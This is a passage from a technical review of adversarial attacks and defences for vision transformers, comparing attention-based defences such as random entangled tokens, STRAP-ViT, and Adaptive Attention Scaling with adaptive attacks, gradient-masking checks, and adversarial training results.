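The second token depends only on the first and the head's weights, not on the image. Gong and colleagues point out that choosing between two tokens in each of 8 heads and 12 layers gives 2⁹⁶ combinations. But this many combinations offers little protection if most respond to an attack similarly, because the attacker only needs an image that fools the typical combination.

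Random tokens alone gave almost no protection. Without adversarial training, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) both with and without the random tokens, and 0.3% under AutoAttack with them. The table therefore compares adversarial training with and without random tokens, using DeiT-tiny on CIFAR-10. PGD and AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The two rows with averaged gradients and the Square row come from the *Supplementary Material for Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer* (2024).

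| Test | Adversarial training | With random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient averaged over 2 draws | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps, gradient averaged over 2 draws | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| AutoAttack | 45.5% | 50.4% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 72.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 26.3% |

The 4.9-point gain under AutoAttack is probably an artefact. AutoAttack combines an improved form of PGD with three other attacks, so a model's accuracy should be no higher under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. This is true of the plain model, but the randomised model is more accurate under AutoAttack, which suggests that the randomness disrupted the attack. AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomised models, and Gong and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

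The large gains in the last two rows have a similar explanation. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so its images end up just across the boundary between two classes, where a fresh random token can change the prediction back. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, but with a noisy model, a higher loss may come from the model's random draw rather than from the change.

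When the attack averages over the randomness, the gain is only 0.6 to 0.7 points, about the same as the standard deviation of accuracy under PGD across repeated runs of the defence (0.76 points). The attack also averaged over only two draws, which is very few. The attacker in all these gradient tests knew the model but not the tokens it would draw next.

Other models show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, a small ViT with adversarial training gained 1.4 points under PGD and 2.1 under AutoAttack, with no loss of clean accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.7%, compared with 48.0% for a model whose adversarial training included random attention dropping. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, DeiT-tiny gained 0.5 points under PGD and lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

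The second token appears to matter more than the noise. With only the first token, DeiT-tiny had 49.34% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.33% for the plain model. Adding more noise by making the tokens four times larger reduced clean accuracy to 60.2% and accuracy under PGD to 38.1%. The random contribution grows with the square of the token's size, because both the key and the value depend on it.

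The method adds 0.4% to the computation for ViT and DeiT on CIFAR-sized images and about 0.1% on ImageNet. For Swin, it adds 0.5–2.2%. Gong and colleagues did not test adversarial patches.

### Finding suspicious tokens and transforming them

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applies randomness only to tokens that look abnormal. The defence acts before the tokens enter the first transformer layer and needs no training.

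A softmax turns the numbers in each token vector into a probability distribution *p*. The defence compares this with a reference distribution *q*, the average for the same position over a set of clean images. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical:

$$s=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)}$$

Here *H* is the entropy. The defence applies a random selection of three transformations, in random order, to each of the 2 to 8 tokens with the highest scores. One projects the vector into a ball of limited size, one shrinks and shifts it, and one applies a softmax to it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that covering half of the patch with transformed tokens is enough to make it ineffective.

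They tested the method on ViT-B/16 with three kinds of adversarial patch. The table shows accuracy for 50×50-pixel patches, without and then with the defence. Caltech-101 is a set of photographs in 101 classes.

| Attack | ImageNet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% → 80.1% | 90.4% → 88.6% |
| Adversarial Patch | 1.2% → 78.3% | 1.3% → 87.5% |
| LAVAN | 0.3% → 78.5% | 2.4% → 87.8% |
| GDPA | 12.9% → 76.1% | 4.3% → 89.2% |

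These results suggest that the defence almost completely removes the effect of the patch, but the attacker made the patches in advance, with full knowledge of the model and none of the defence. The attacker therefore did not optimise them to look statistically normal or to survive the transformations, and did not average over the defence's randomness.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack that keeps the patch's divergence score below the highest score in the clean image and accounts for all three transformations while optimising the patch. They report that it lowers accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, but they give no table of results for it and don't state the number of steps or random draws. If they mean percentage points, accuracy on ImageNet could fall to about 65%, much lower than the results in the table suggest.

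A more thorough adaptive attack looks feasible. Applying one or more of the three transformations in any order gives only 15 combinations, so an attacker could average over all of them, although random settings within each transformation would add some variety. Some combinations may also have little effect. ViT-B/16 normalises every token before attention, which cancels any change in the token's overall size. A transformation that only shrinks the token therefore leaves its first-layer query, key and value almost unchanged, and weakens the patch only through the skip connection.

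The published results also contain errors. Every figure for an attack with two, three or four patches, with or without the defence, is identical to a figure for the single-patch GDPA attack. One top-5 accuracy, the share of images where the correct class is among the model's five best guesses, is 100.3%. The reported settings also don't fit the rule about covering half of the patch. Two patches of 40×40 pixels contain 3,200 pixels, and the four tokens that the defence transforms in that test cover at most 1,024 of them, or 32%. Until someone repeats the experiments, the near-complete recovery in the table is weak evidence that the defence works.

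Scoring the tokens should add little running time, because it takes time proportional to their number and length, while attention compares every pair of tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give this estimate but report no measured running time.

### Tokens that the attacker doesn't know

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) replaces random draws with a fixed secret. The defender appends a few tokens to the input of a pre-trained transformer and trains only those tokens, leaving the model's weights frozen. Training aims to make the features extracted from both clean and attacked images as close as possible, as measured by cosine similarity, to those that the original model extracts from the clean versions. Because the model doesn't change, a defender can combine the tokens with adversarial training.

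Every query can attend to the extra tokens, so they take some of the attention weight that would otherwise go to the image, and their values add a correction to the output. The attacker may know the pre-trained model, which is often public, but not the tokens.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence may rely on a secret key but not on a secret method. The tokens could serve as the key, since a defender can train new ones without retraining the model. But an attacker who knows the method can train substitute tokens on the same public model and optimise an image against them. If that image also fools the model with the real tokens, keeping them secret offers little protection. If the real tokens leak, the attacker can differentiate through the whole model, which is fixed and so has no randomness to average over. A designer should therefore measure robust accuracy against both an attacker with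 substitute tokens and an attacker with the real ones.

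## Testing the defence with attacks built for it

Researchers usually test attention defences with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the ordinary classification loss. The gradient that this attack follows is the first thing to check, because the defence may be masking it.

### Does the attack reach the attention weights?

The gradient through the attention weights is usually about a twentieth the size of the gradient through the values, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gap narrows towards the end of the network. In the last layer of six ViT and DeiT models, the ratio was typically between a tenth and a half.

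A designer can check how much of an attack acts through the attention weights by computing the pixel gradient twice, once normally and once with the attention weights held constant. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, the attack hardly tests a defence that changes those weights. The comparison is worth making with and without the defence, in case the defence shrinks the gradient through the attention weights.

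Bounded perturbations can also leave attention mostly unchanged. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked DeiT-small with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by less than one brightness level. The attention maps they show stayed close to the clean ones even in deeper layers, whereas their own patch attack changed the maps a lot. A defence meant to stop attacks from capturing attention therefore needs to be tested with an attack that does so.

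### Attention-Fool: a loss on the logits

Attention-Fool, the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, rewards the patch directly for attracting queries. Let *k* be the patch's token and z the attention logit that query *j* gives it in head *h* of layer *l*. The attack averages these logits over the N queries and combines the heads and layers with a soft maximum:

$$L^{hl}=\frac1N\sum_j z^{hl}_{jk},\qquad L_{\text{attention}}=\log\sum_{l,h}e^{L^{hl}}$$

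The attacker maximises the classification loss together with a soft maximum of the patch's attention logits across heads. The soft maximum lets the attack concentrate on the heads whose attention is easiest to draw to the patch. A second version uses only the class token's logit for the patch, since the classifier takes that token as its input.

The attack's loss acts on the logits because the softmax can make gradients very small. Suppose a query attends to two tokens, and the attacker's token has a logit 10 below the other's. The derivative of its attention weight with respect to its logit is only 0.000045. A loss on the logit itself has a derivative of 1, about 22,000 times as large.

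Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner. Each gradient attack ran for 250 steps, some with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones. The table shows robust accuracy. Models marked "384" take 384×384-pixel images, where the patch covers 0.17% of the image.

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
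|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.4% | 69.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 13.5% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD, class-token logit loss | 2.6% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| PGD, momentum | 3.1% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| PGD, momentum, class-token logit loss | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 40.6% |
| Random search without gradients | 49.8% | 65.9% | 44.0% | 57.3% | 71.2% |

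With momentum, the attention loss lowers ViT-B-384's accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. Momentum alone strengthens the attack about as much as the attention loss does on this model, and much more on the DeiT models. A weak optimiser can therefore make an evaluation overstate robustness as easily as the wrong loss can.

The attention loss can also weaken an attack. The version that averages over all queries left DeiT-B with 19.3% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for momentum alone. Lovisotto and colleagues rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1 so that heads with large vectors do not dominate the loss. Without this step, the same attack was much weaker and left DeiT-B with 78.3% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy. Testing with only that version would make an undefended model look almost immune. It is safer to run the ordinary loss as well and count an image as robust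 only if every attack fails on it.

The best layer to target differs between models. Targeting only the first layer reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.0%, but DeiT-B's only to 36.3%. A loss covering all layers reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.3%. Targeting all layers is a sensible default, especially against a defence that changes only some of them.

### DETR, where the attack clearly works through attention

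DETR is an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make it miss objects using a 64×64-pixel patch near a corner of the image, covering less than 0.64% of it. Their attention loss targeted just one token, out of at least 625, in the first transformer layer. The table shows mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100. They ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch to avoid counting damage directly beneath it.

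| Convolutional part of DETR | Clean | Classification loss | Both losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

In all four versions, misdirecting attention in one layer did more damage than attacking the detector's output, even though the attention loss did not reward missed objects. With smaller patches, attacking the output sometimes did more damage. On the ResNet50 version with the finer grid, a 48×48-pixel patch lowered the score to 27.7 with the classification loss, but only to 32.6 with the attention loss alone.

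The ResNet101 versions would be good models on which to test a cap or a raised temperature. If limiting attention weights does not help them, it is unlikely to help models where the patch also affects the output through its values.

### Patch-Fool: a loss on the weights

Patch-Fool rewards attention after the softmax. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose the image patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over heads and queries.
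2. Add up the attention weights on that patch over all layers, heads and queries, multiply the sum by 0.002 and add it to the classification loss.
3. If a layer's attention gradient points against the classification gradient, remove the opposing component.
4. Update the patch for 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each pixel.

Step 3 makes a large difference. When Fu and colleagues attacked DeiT-B with one patch on 2,500 ImageNet images, the classification loss alone left it with 22.1% robust accuracy. Simply adding the attention loss made the attack much weaker, raising robust accuracy to 63.5%. Removing the conflicting component lowered it to 19.0%, about 3 points below the result with the classification loss alone.

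Lovisotto and colleagues also found that a loss on the attention weights could weaken an attack. They used a fixed patch position and replaced Adam with PGD with momentum. Under this attack, accuracy was 17.5% on ViT-B and 52.9% on DeiT-B, compared with 3.1% and 16.8% when the attack used the classification loss alone. They attribute the weaker attack to softmax saturation. But they do not say whether they kept the step that removes conflicting gradients, and their DeiT-B result resembles the one Fu and colleagues got without that step.

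For a defended model, the attention loss should act on quantities that the defence has not yet compressed. The details depend on the defence:

- For a changed temperature or learned scaling, reward the dot product before the scaling.
- For the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM), reward the logit before the squeeze.
- For Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP), also reward the predictor for leaving the patch's token unpooled.
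- For the Attention Diversification Loss (ADL), target the class token.
- For robust averaging, keep the patch's value close enough to the clean output that the defence does not discard it.

### Output temperature and hidden gradients

An earlier defence hid gradients by changing the temperature of the output softmax, which turns final class scores into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this defence, called defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network at a high output temperature, trained a second on the first network's class probabilities at the same temperature, and ran the second at a temperature of 1. The success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95.9% to 0.5% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10.

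Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to gradients shrinking by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Today a reduction of that size would be a warning sign. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported successful attacks on the defence, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) notes that distillation can also be seen as an example of gradient masking.

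Suppose a network is trained with its output scores divided by a temperature of 50, and it learns to score the correct class 5 units above the others after the division. The raw scores then differ by 250. At a temperature of 1, a wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient of the classification loss is then exactly 0, although a small change to the image may still alter the prediction.

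An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the final scores by 50 before computing the loss. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ordinary classifiers at high output temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1. They argue that using 1 in the attack avoids weakening the gradients. But training at a high temperature encourages larger raw scores, so the gradients are most likely to vanish at a temperature of 1. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) uses a different loss from PGD.

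| Model | Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 1 | 98.3% | 0% | 31.7% |
| ViT-small | 10 | 98.1% | 89.1% | 31.9% |
| ViT-small | 50 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 36.1% |

At a temperature of 50, PGD fools the ViT on fewer than 1% of images, while C&W fools it on about 60% with the same pixel limit, so PGD must be missing most of the errors. C&W probably misses some too, because at a temperature of 1 it leaves 31.7% accuracy on a model that PGD reduces to 0%.

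Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to small gradients and to the lack of a single likely wrong class for PGD to move towards. That explains why PGD fails, but not why the model would have fewer errors. They acknowledge that the models do not resist targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class. They also set aside two of the attacks in AutoAttack because these select a target class. But a real attacker can also select a target class, and on CIFAR-10 can try all nine wrong classes in turn and succeed if any of them works.

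They also tried the temperature in adversarial training. Raising it from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 49.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. The temperature applied only to the clean-image part of the loss. A high temperature shrinks the gradient of that part, so training gives more weight to the attacked images, which could account for the gain. PGD was the only attack in this test.

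### Changing the scale inside attention

Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that the same numerical problem occurs inside attention, where it is worse because every block has a softmax. In a normally trained ViT-B/16, they measured gaps between the largest and second-largest logit that run to tens in the first block and to hundreds in the last. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the largest gets a weight of exactly 0, and no gradient flows through that weight. In 16-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 17 is enough.

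They then multiplied all the attention logits in an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 by the same factor and attacked the modified model with 100 steps of PGD, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels. A factor of 10 corresponds to an attention temperature of 0.1, and a factor of 0.01 to a temperature of 100. The fooling rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Factor | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 fooling rate | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 fooling rate |
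|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.71% | 66.78% | 22.1% | 61.03% | 31.78% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 87.43% | 61.10% | 30.1% | 62.47% | 30.01% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.22% | 60.87% | 30.2% | 62.04% | 28.12% | 54.7% |
| 0.01 | 87.01% | 59.43% | 31.7% | 61.79% | 28.01% | 54.7% |
| 0.001 | 86.79% | 60.14% | 30.7% | 61.42% | 27.76% | 54.8% |
| 0.0001 | 86.23% | 60.23% | 30.2% | 61.13% | 28.45% | 53.5% |

Sharpening attention tenfold raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.7 points. The likely explanation is gradient masking, so a defence that lowers the attention temperature could show a similar gain without making the model more robust. Flattening attention has a much smaller effect. At a setting of 0.0001, the fooling rate on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as for the unchanged model, so the lower robust accuracy comes from lower clean accuracy.

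In the last row, a factor of 0.0001 turns a logit gap of 100 into 0.01, which makes the attention weights almost uniform in every layer. Yet clean accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. Either this model hardly depends on its attention weights, in which case masking their gradients cannot hinder an attack much, or the factor did not act as the formula describes.

### Adaptive Attention Scaling

A single factor may not suit every layer, so Jain and Dutta developed Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), which finds a factor for each attention block:

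1. Add random noise to the factors.
2. Take ten gradient steps that push the rescaled model's internal features away from the original model's, as measured by LPIPS, a distance between network features.
3. Keep every factor between 0.0000001 and 1, so that attention can only become flatter.
4. Run an ordinary attack on the rescaled model.

On CIFAR-10, AAS lowered accuracy under PGD from 61.1% to 58.0%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (87.4% and 87.3%). It also lowered accuracy under GAMA, a stronger attack, from 59.8% to 57.6%. Ordinary PGD did not match AAS even when run for 1,000 steps. Swin and LeViT showed similar drops.

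Jain and Dutta present these drops as the result of a stronger attack, but their procedure also changes the model. According to their *Supplementary*, they adjust the factors on training data, fix them, then attack the rescaled model and report its accuracy. Unlike rescaling the final class scores, rescaling attention logits can change predictions, so an image that fools the rescaled model may not fool the original.

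The scores therefore mix two effects. A tester can separate these effects by finding adversarial images with the rescaled model and then testing the real model on those images. Running the original attack in 64-bit arithmetic would test the underflow explanation more directly, because exponentials then reach zero only at gaps of about 745 and the model is otherwise the same.

AutoAttack gives some evidence of hidden errors without changing the model. On another adversarially trained ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.1% under PGD with 100 steps and 53.1% under AutoAttack. PGD with AAS left 54.2% and took much less computation than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack also uses different losses from PGD, so attention may not explain the whole 6-point difference between them.

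These results do not support smoothing as a defence against bounded perturbations. If the flattened model is an accurate proxy for the original, smoothing exposes errors the original already had; otherwise, smoothing has made the model slightly less robust.

The supplement also applies AAS to adversarial patches. The model was a normally trained ViT-B/16 with 83.6% clean accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the attacker could change one 8×8-pixel region. Adding AAS lowered robust accuracy from 71.4% to 69.1% under a version of Patch-Fool and from 75.0% to 70.5% under the attack of Gu and colleagues. AAS only flattens attention, so flattening reduced robustness here, whereas it increased robustness in the published results for Smoothed Attention. This does not refute those results, because AAS set its factors to disturb the model's features and the patch covered only a quarter of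 a token.

### Averaging over random draws

If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker should average the gradient over *n* draws before each step:

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_r(x),y\big)$$

Here f_r is the model with the *r*-th set of random numbers. Suppose the gradient at some pixel varies between draws with a standard deviation ten times its mean. If the variation is roughly normal, one draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, and averaging two draws gives it 56% of the time. It takes 100 draws to reach 84% and 400 to reach 98%. If the noise was this large in the test of random entangled tokens, the two draws used there were little better than one. A tester should keep doubling the number of draws, *n*, until robust accuracy stops falling.

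Another useful test is to attack the model with its random numbers fixed and known to the attacker. If the model then does no better than the undefended one, all the protection comes from the attacker not knowing those numbers.

Scoring a randomised defence also takes several runs per image, because a single run has an 80% chance of missing an image that fools the model in 20% of runs. An attacker who can submit that image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Robust accuracy for a randomised defence should therefore come with the number of attempts the attacker gets.

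### Position, alignment and strength

Fu and colleagues also found that patch position matters less for undefended transformers than for convolutional networks. Choosing the patch by its attention instead of at random lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 24.8% to 22.1%, while choosing it by its gradient lowered ResNet-50's from 31.6% to 24.0%. A defence that pools neighbouring tokens or restricts attention could make a transformer more sensitive to position, so the attacker should search for positions again using the defended model's attention, not the original model's.

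Against an undefended model, the patch should line up with the token grid and fill a whole token. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy for a 16×16 patch, 24.2% for 14×14 and 65.3% for 8×8. The best position may be different if the defence caps each token's weight. A 16×16 patch centred on a corner of the grid touches four tokens, each with its own cap, but the attacker controls only a quarter of each token's pixels. The attack could therefore be stronger or weaker there, and the tester has to optimise the patch again at that position to find out.

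The strength of an attack can change which model appears more robust. Fu and colleagues limited how far the pixels in one patch could change. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, DeiT-small was more accurate than ResNet-50 (66.8% against 51.2%), but with a limit of 128 it was less accurate (14.5% against 24.6%). Adding a second patch reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 1.3%. A defence that helps against one unrestricted patch should therefore also be tested against two or more patches and against weaker changes.

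### More steps and searches without gradients

Robust accuracy should level off as the number of attack steps grows. If it is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure is too high. Levelling off does not show that the figure is accurate, though, because extra steps cannot restore a gradient that the softmax has removed.

Raising the pixel limit is another way to check the attack. At 128 levels out of 255, an attacker can make every image almost uniformly grey, so accuracy well above chance means the attack has failed. Jain and Dutta found that an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 still had some accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 100 levels. With AAS, accuracy reached zero at about 60 levels.

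Attacks without gradients can expose gradient masking, but withstanding them is weak evidence that a model is robust. In the table of patch attacks above, random search left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, while PGD with momentum left 3.1%. The gradient attack is broken if random search does better against the defended model, or if patches made for the undefended model fool the defended model more often than patches made for the defended model.

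### A checklist

The last column covers the published evidence on defences that change the attention step or the tokens entering it.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Published attention defences |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the attention logits, with momentum, alongside the ordinary loss | Accuracy falls well below the ordinary result | RAM kept a benefit against the logit loss. The others have no reported test. |
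| Images found on copies with rescaled logits, scored on the real model | The copies reveal new errors | None has a reported pass. |
| Gradient averaged over enough random draws | The gain shrinks as draws increase | None has a clear pass. Random entangled tokens gained under one point on DeiT-tiny with only two draws, and the number of draws is unclear for RAM and STRAP-ViT. |
| Patches on and off the grid, at several positions and sizes | One placement or size defeats the defence | None has a full pass. RAM helped at four patch sizes, but less as the patch grew. |
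| Steps increased until accuracy levels off | Accuracy is still falling | RAM kept a benefit after 400 steps. SpecFormer gained only 0.2 points after 100, and TAP and ADL faced only five. |
| AutoAttack or a search without gradients | Most of the gain disappears | RAM kept a benefit under AutoAttack, as did ProTransformer under word-replacement attacks on text. JaSMin and SpecFormer lost most of theirs. |
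| Pixel limit raised until the attack must succeed | Accuracy stays above chance | None has a reported pass. |

RAM has the best record, but only for image segmentation. Smoothed Attention, the simplest defence for image classifiers, has no reported pass in any row of the table. Testing it against the logit loss would take little work. It would mean applying temperatures from 1 to 1.3 to a trained DeiT, running Attention-Fool with momentum at each temperature, and comparing the results with those from the ordinary loss.

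## Comparing with adversarial training and certified patch defences

Adversarial training is the standard defence against bounded perturbations. The standard defence against adversarial patches is to classify partial views of the image and take a vote, which gives a certified accuracy. A change to attention is worth making only if it outperforms these methods, improves them or needs much less compute.

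### What adversarial training achieves

Vision transformers are harder to train on attacked images than convolutional networks. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that ViT-B learned poorly from random starting weights. Pre-training on ordinary photographs raised its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points. Without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, ViT-B and DeiT-small stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Their full training recipe brought ViT-B to 49.1%.

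Most of the progress since then has come from more data and larger models. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViT-L/2, a large transformer with 2×2-pixel patches. For CIFAR-10, they added 50 million generated images to the real ones and trained for 10,000 epochs. The table compares their results with the top entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. In these results, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

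| Data | Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Mo and colleagues | 83.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, RobustBench | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The ViT-L/2 scores would top both leaderboards but are not listed on either, so they remain Wu and colleagues' own measurements. Generated images account for much of the gain. A smaller ViT-B/2 trained only on real images had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of its training images were generated, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

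On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4 levels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their model has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion web images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a trial with ViT-B/16, using small images cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

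These transformers use ordinary softmax attention, which therefore does not prevent high robustness to bounded perturbations. It also does not seem to put transformers at a disadvantage after adversarial training. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 was 1.3 points more accurate than a ResNet50 of similar size on clean ImageNet images and 4.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

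### Dropping attention gradients during training

Mo and colleagues also proposed Attention Random Dropping (ARD), which changes how the training attack computes its gradient. An attention block adds its output A(z) to its input z, so the gradient can pass back through attention or through the skip connection. ARD multiplies the attention part by a random number *u*:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}+1$$

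Here z′ is the sum of A(z) and z, and *u* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. At the start of training *p* is 1, so the attack uses no gradient through attention. Over the first 5 to 20 epochs *p* falls steadily to 0, after which adversarial training continues as usual. The image always passes through the complete model, and the finished model has ordinary attention. ARD therefore starts training with weaker attacks and leaves the softmax unchanged.

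The table shows accuracy without ARD, then with it. ConViT is a transformer whose attention starts out behaving partly like a convolution.

| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Imagenette clean | Imagenette AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.2% → 84.2% | 49.1% → 49.7% | 93.4% → 94.8% | 67.0% → 68.2% |
| DeiT-small | 81.4% → 81.8% | 47.4% → 47.6% | 92.2% → 90.8% | 63.4% → 65.8% |
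| DeiT-tiny | 75.5% → 78.0% | 43.6% → 45.5% | 82.4% → 87.6% | 53.8% → 62.8% |
| ConViT-B | 61.5% → 85.4% | 34.2% → 49.2% | 92.2% → 93.8% | 68.0% → 69.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 81.2% | 46.9% → 44.4% | 96.4% → 97.0% | 74.6% → 75.8% |

The largest gain, for ConViT-B on CIFAR-10, probably comes from fixing a training run that had gone badly, since clean accuracy also rose by 24 points. ViT-B and DeiT-small each gained less than one point on CIFAR-10, and Swin-B got worse. The Imagenette scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test images, so ViT-B's gain of 1.2 points there amounts to six images. Mo and colleagues also chose the best warm-up length for each model, an advantage the plain models did not have.

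A second warm-up removes the perturbation from randomly chosen image patches without changing the attention gradients. It helped about as much as ARD and raised ViT-B to 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Using both methods improved AutoAttack accuracy for all ten models on both datasets. The benefit may therefore come from starting with easier attacks, however they are made easier. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) contains a similar result for a fast form of adversarial training that tends to be unstable. Dropout after attention and dropping random image patches both stabilised it, but only dropping patches saved computation.

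### Training with rescaled attention

Jain and Dutta used Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) in training as well as in attacks. Every few epochs, AAS searches for new factors to scale the attention logits, and training continues with them. They intended this to keep the logits small enough that the softmax does not mask the gradients used by the training attack. Repeating the search also limits how far the model can undo the scaling by enlarging its query and key maps. Gaps of 5 to 40 epochs between searches worked about equally well, but searching much more often, or only once or twice in 110 epochs, worked less well.

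They added AAS to several kinds of adversarial training on ViT-B/16, with the usual limit of 8 levels. TRADES trains the model to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version, and AWP also perturbs the model's weights during training. Each cell shows accuracy without AAS, then with it.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
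| PGD | 86.1% → 85.3% | 53.1% → 56.6% | 60.0% → 62.1% | 25.8% → 27.7% |
| TRADES | 86.3% → 87.5% | 54.0% → 57.3% | 61.0% → 63.1% | 26.0% → 28.1% |
| TRADES and AWP | 86.2% → 87.1% | 56.0% → 57.7% | 62.8% → 63.1% | 27.0% → 29.4% |
| Recipe of Mo and colleagues | 86.4% → 86.7% | 55.0% → 56.8% | 61.8% → 61.4% | 27.0% → 28.4% |

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AAS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points with either PGD or TRADES training and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. It adds less than 1% to the computation.

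With PGD training on CIFAR-10, adding AAS lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD by one point but raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points, so a tester who ran only PGD would have concluded that AAS does harm. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 6.0 points to 1.5, as one would expect if training had removed some gradient masking. The model trained with AAS also passes the test of a raised pixel limit, which the model trained without AAS fails. With AAS, accuracy under 20-step PGD reaches zero at a limit of about 65 levels.

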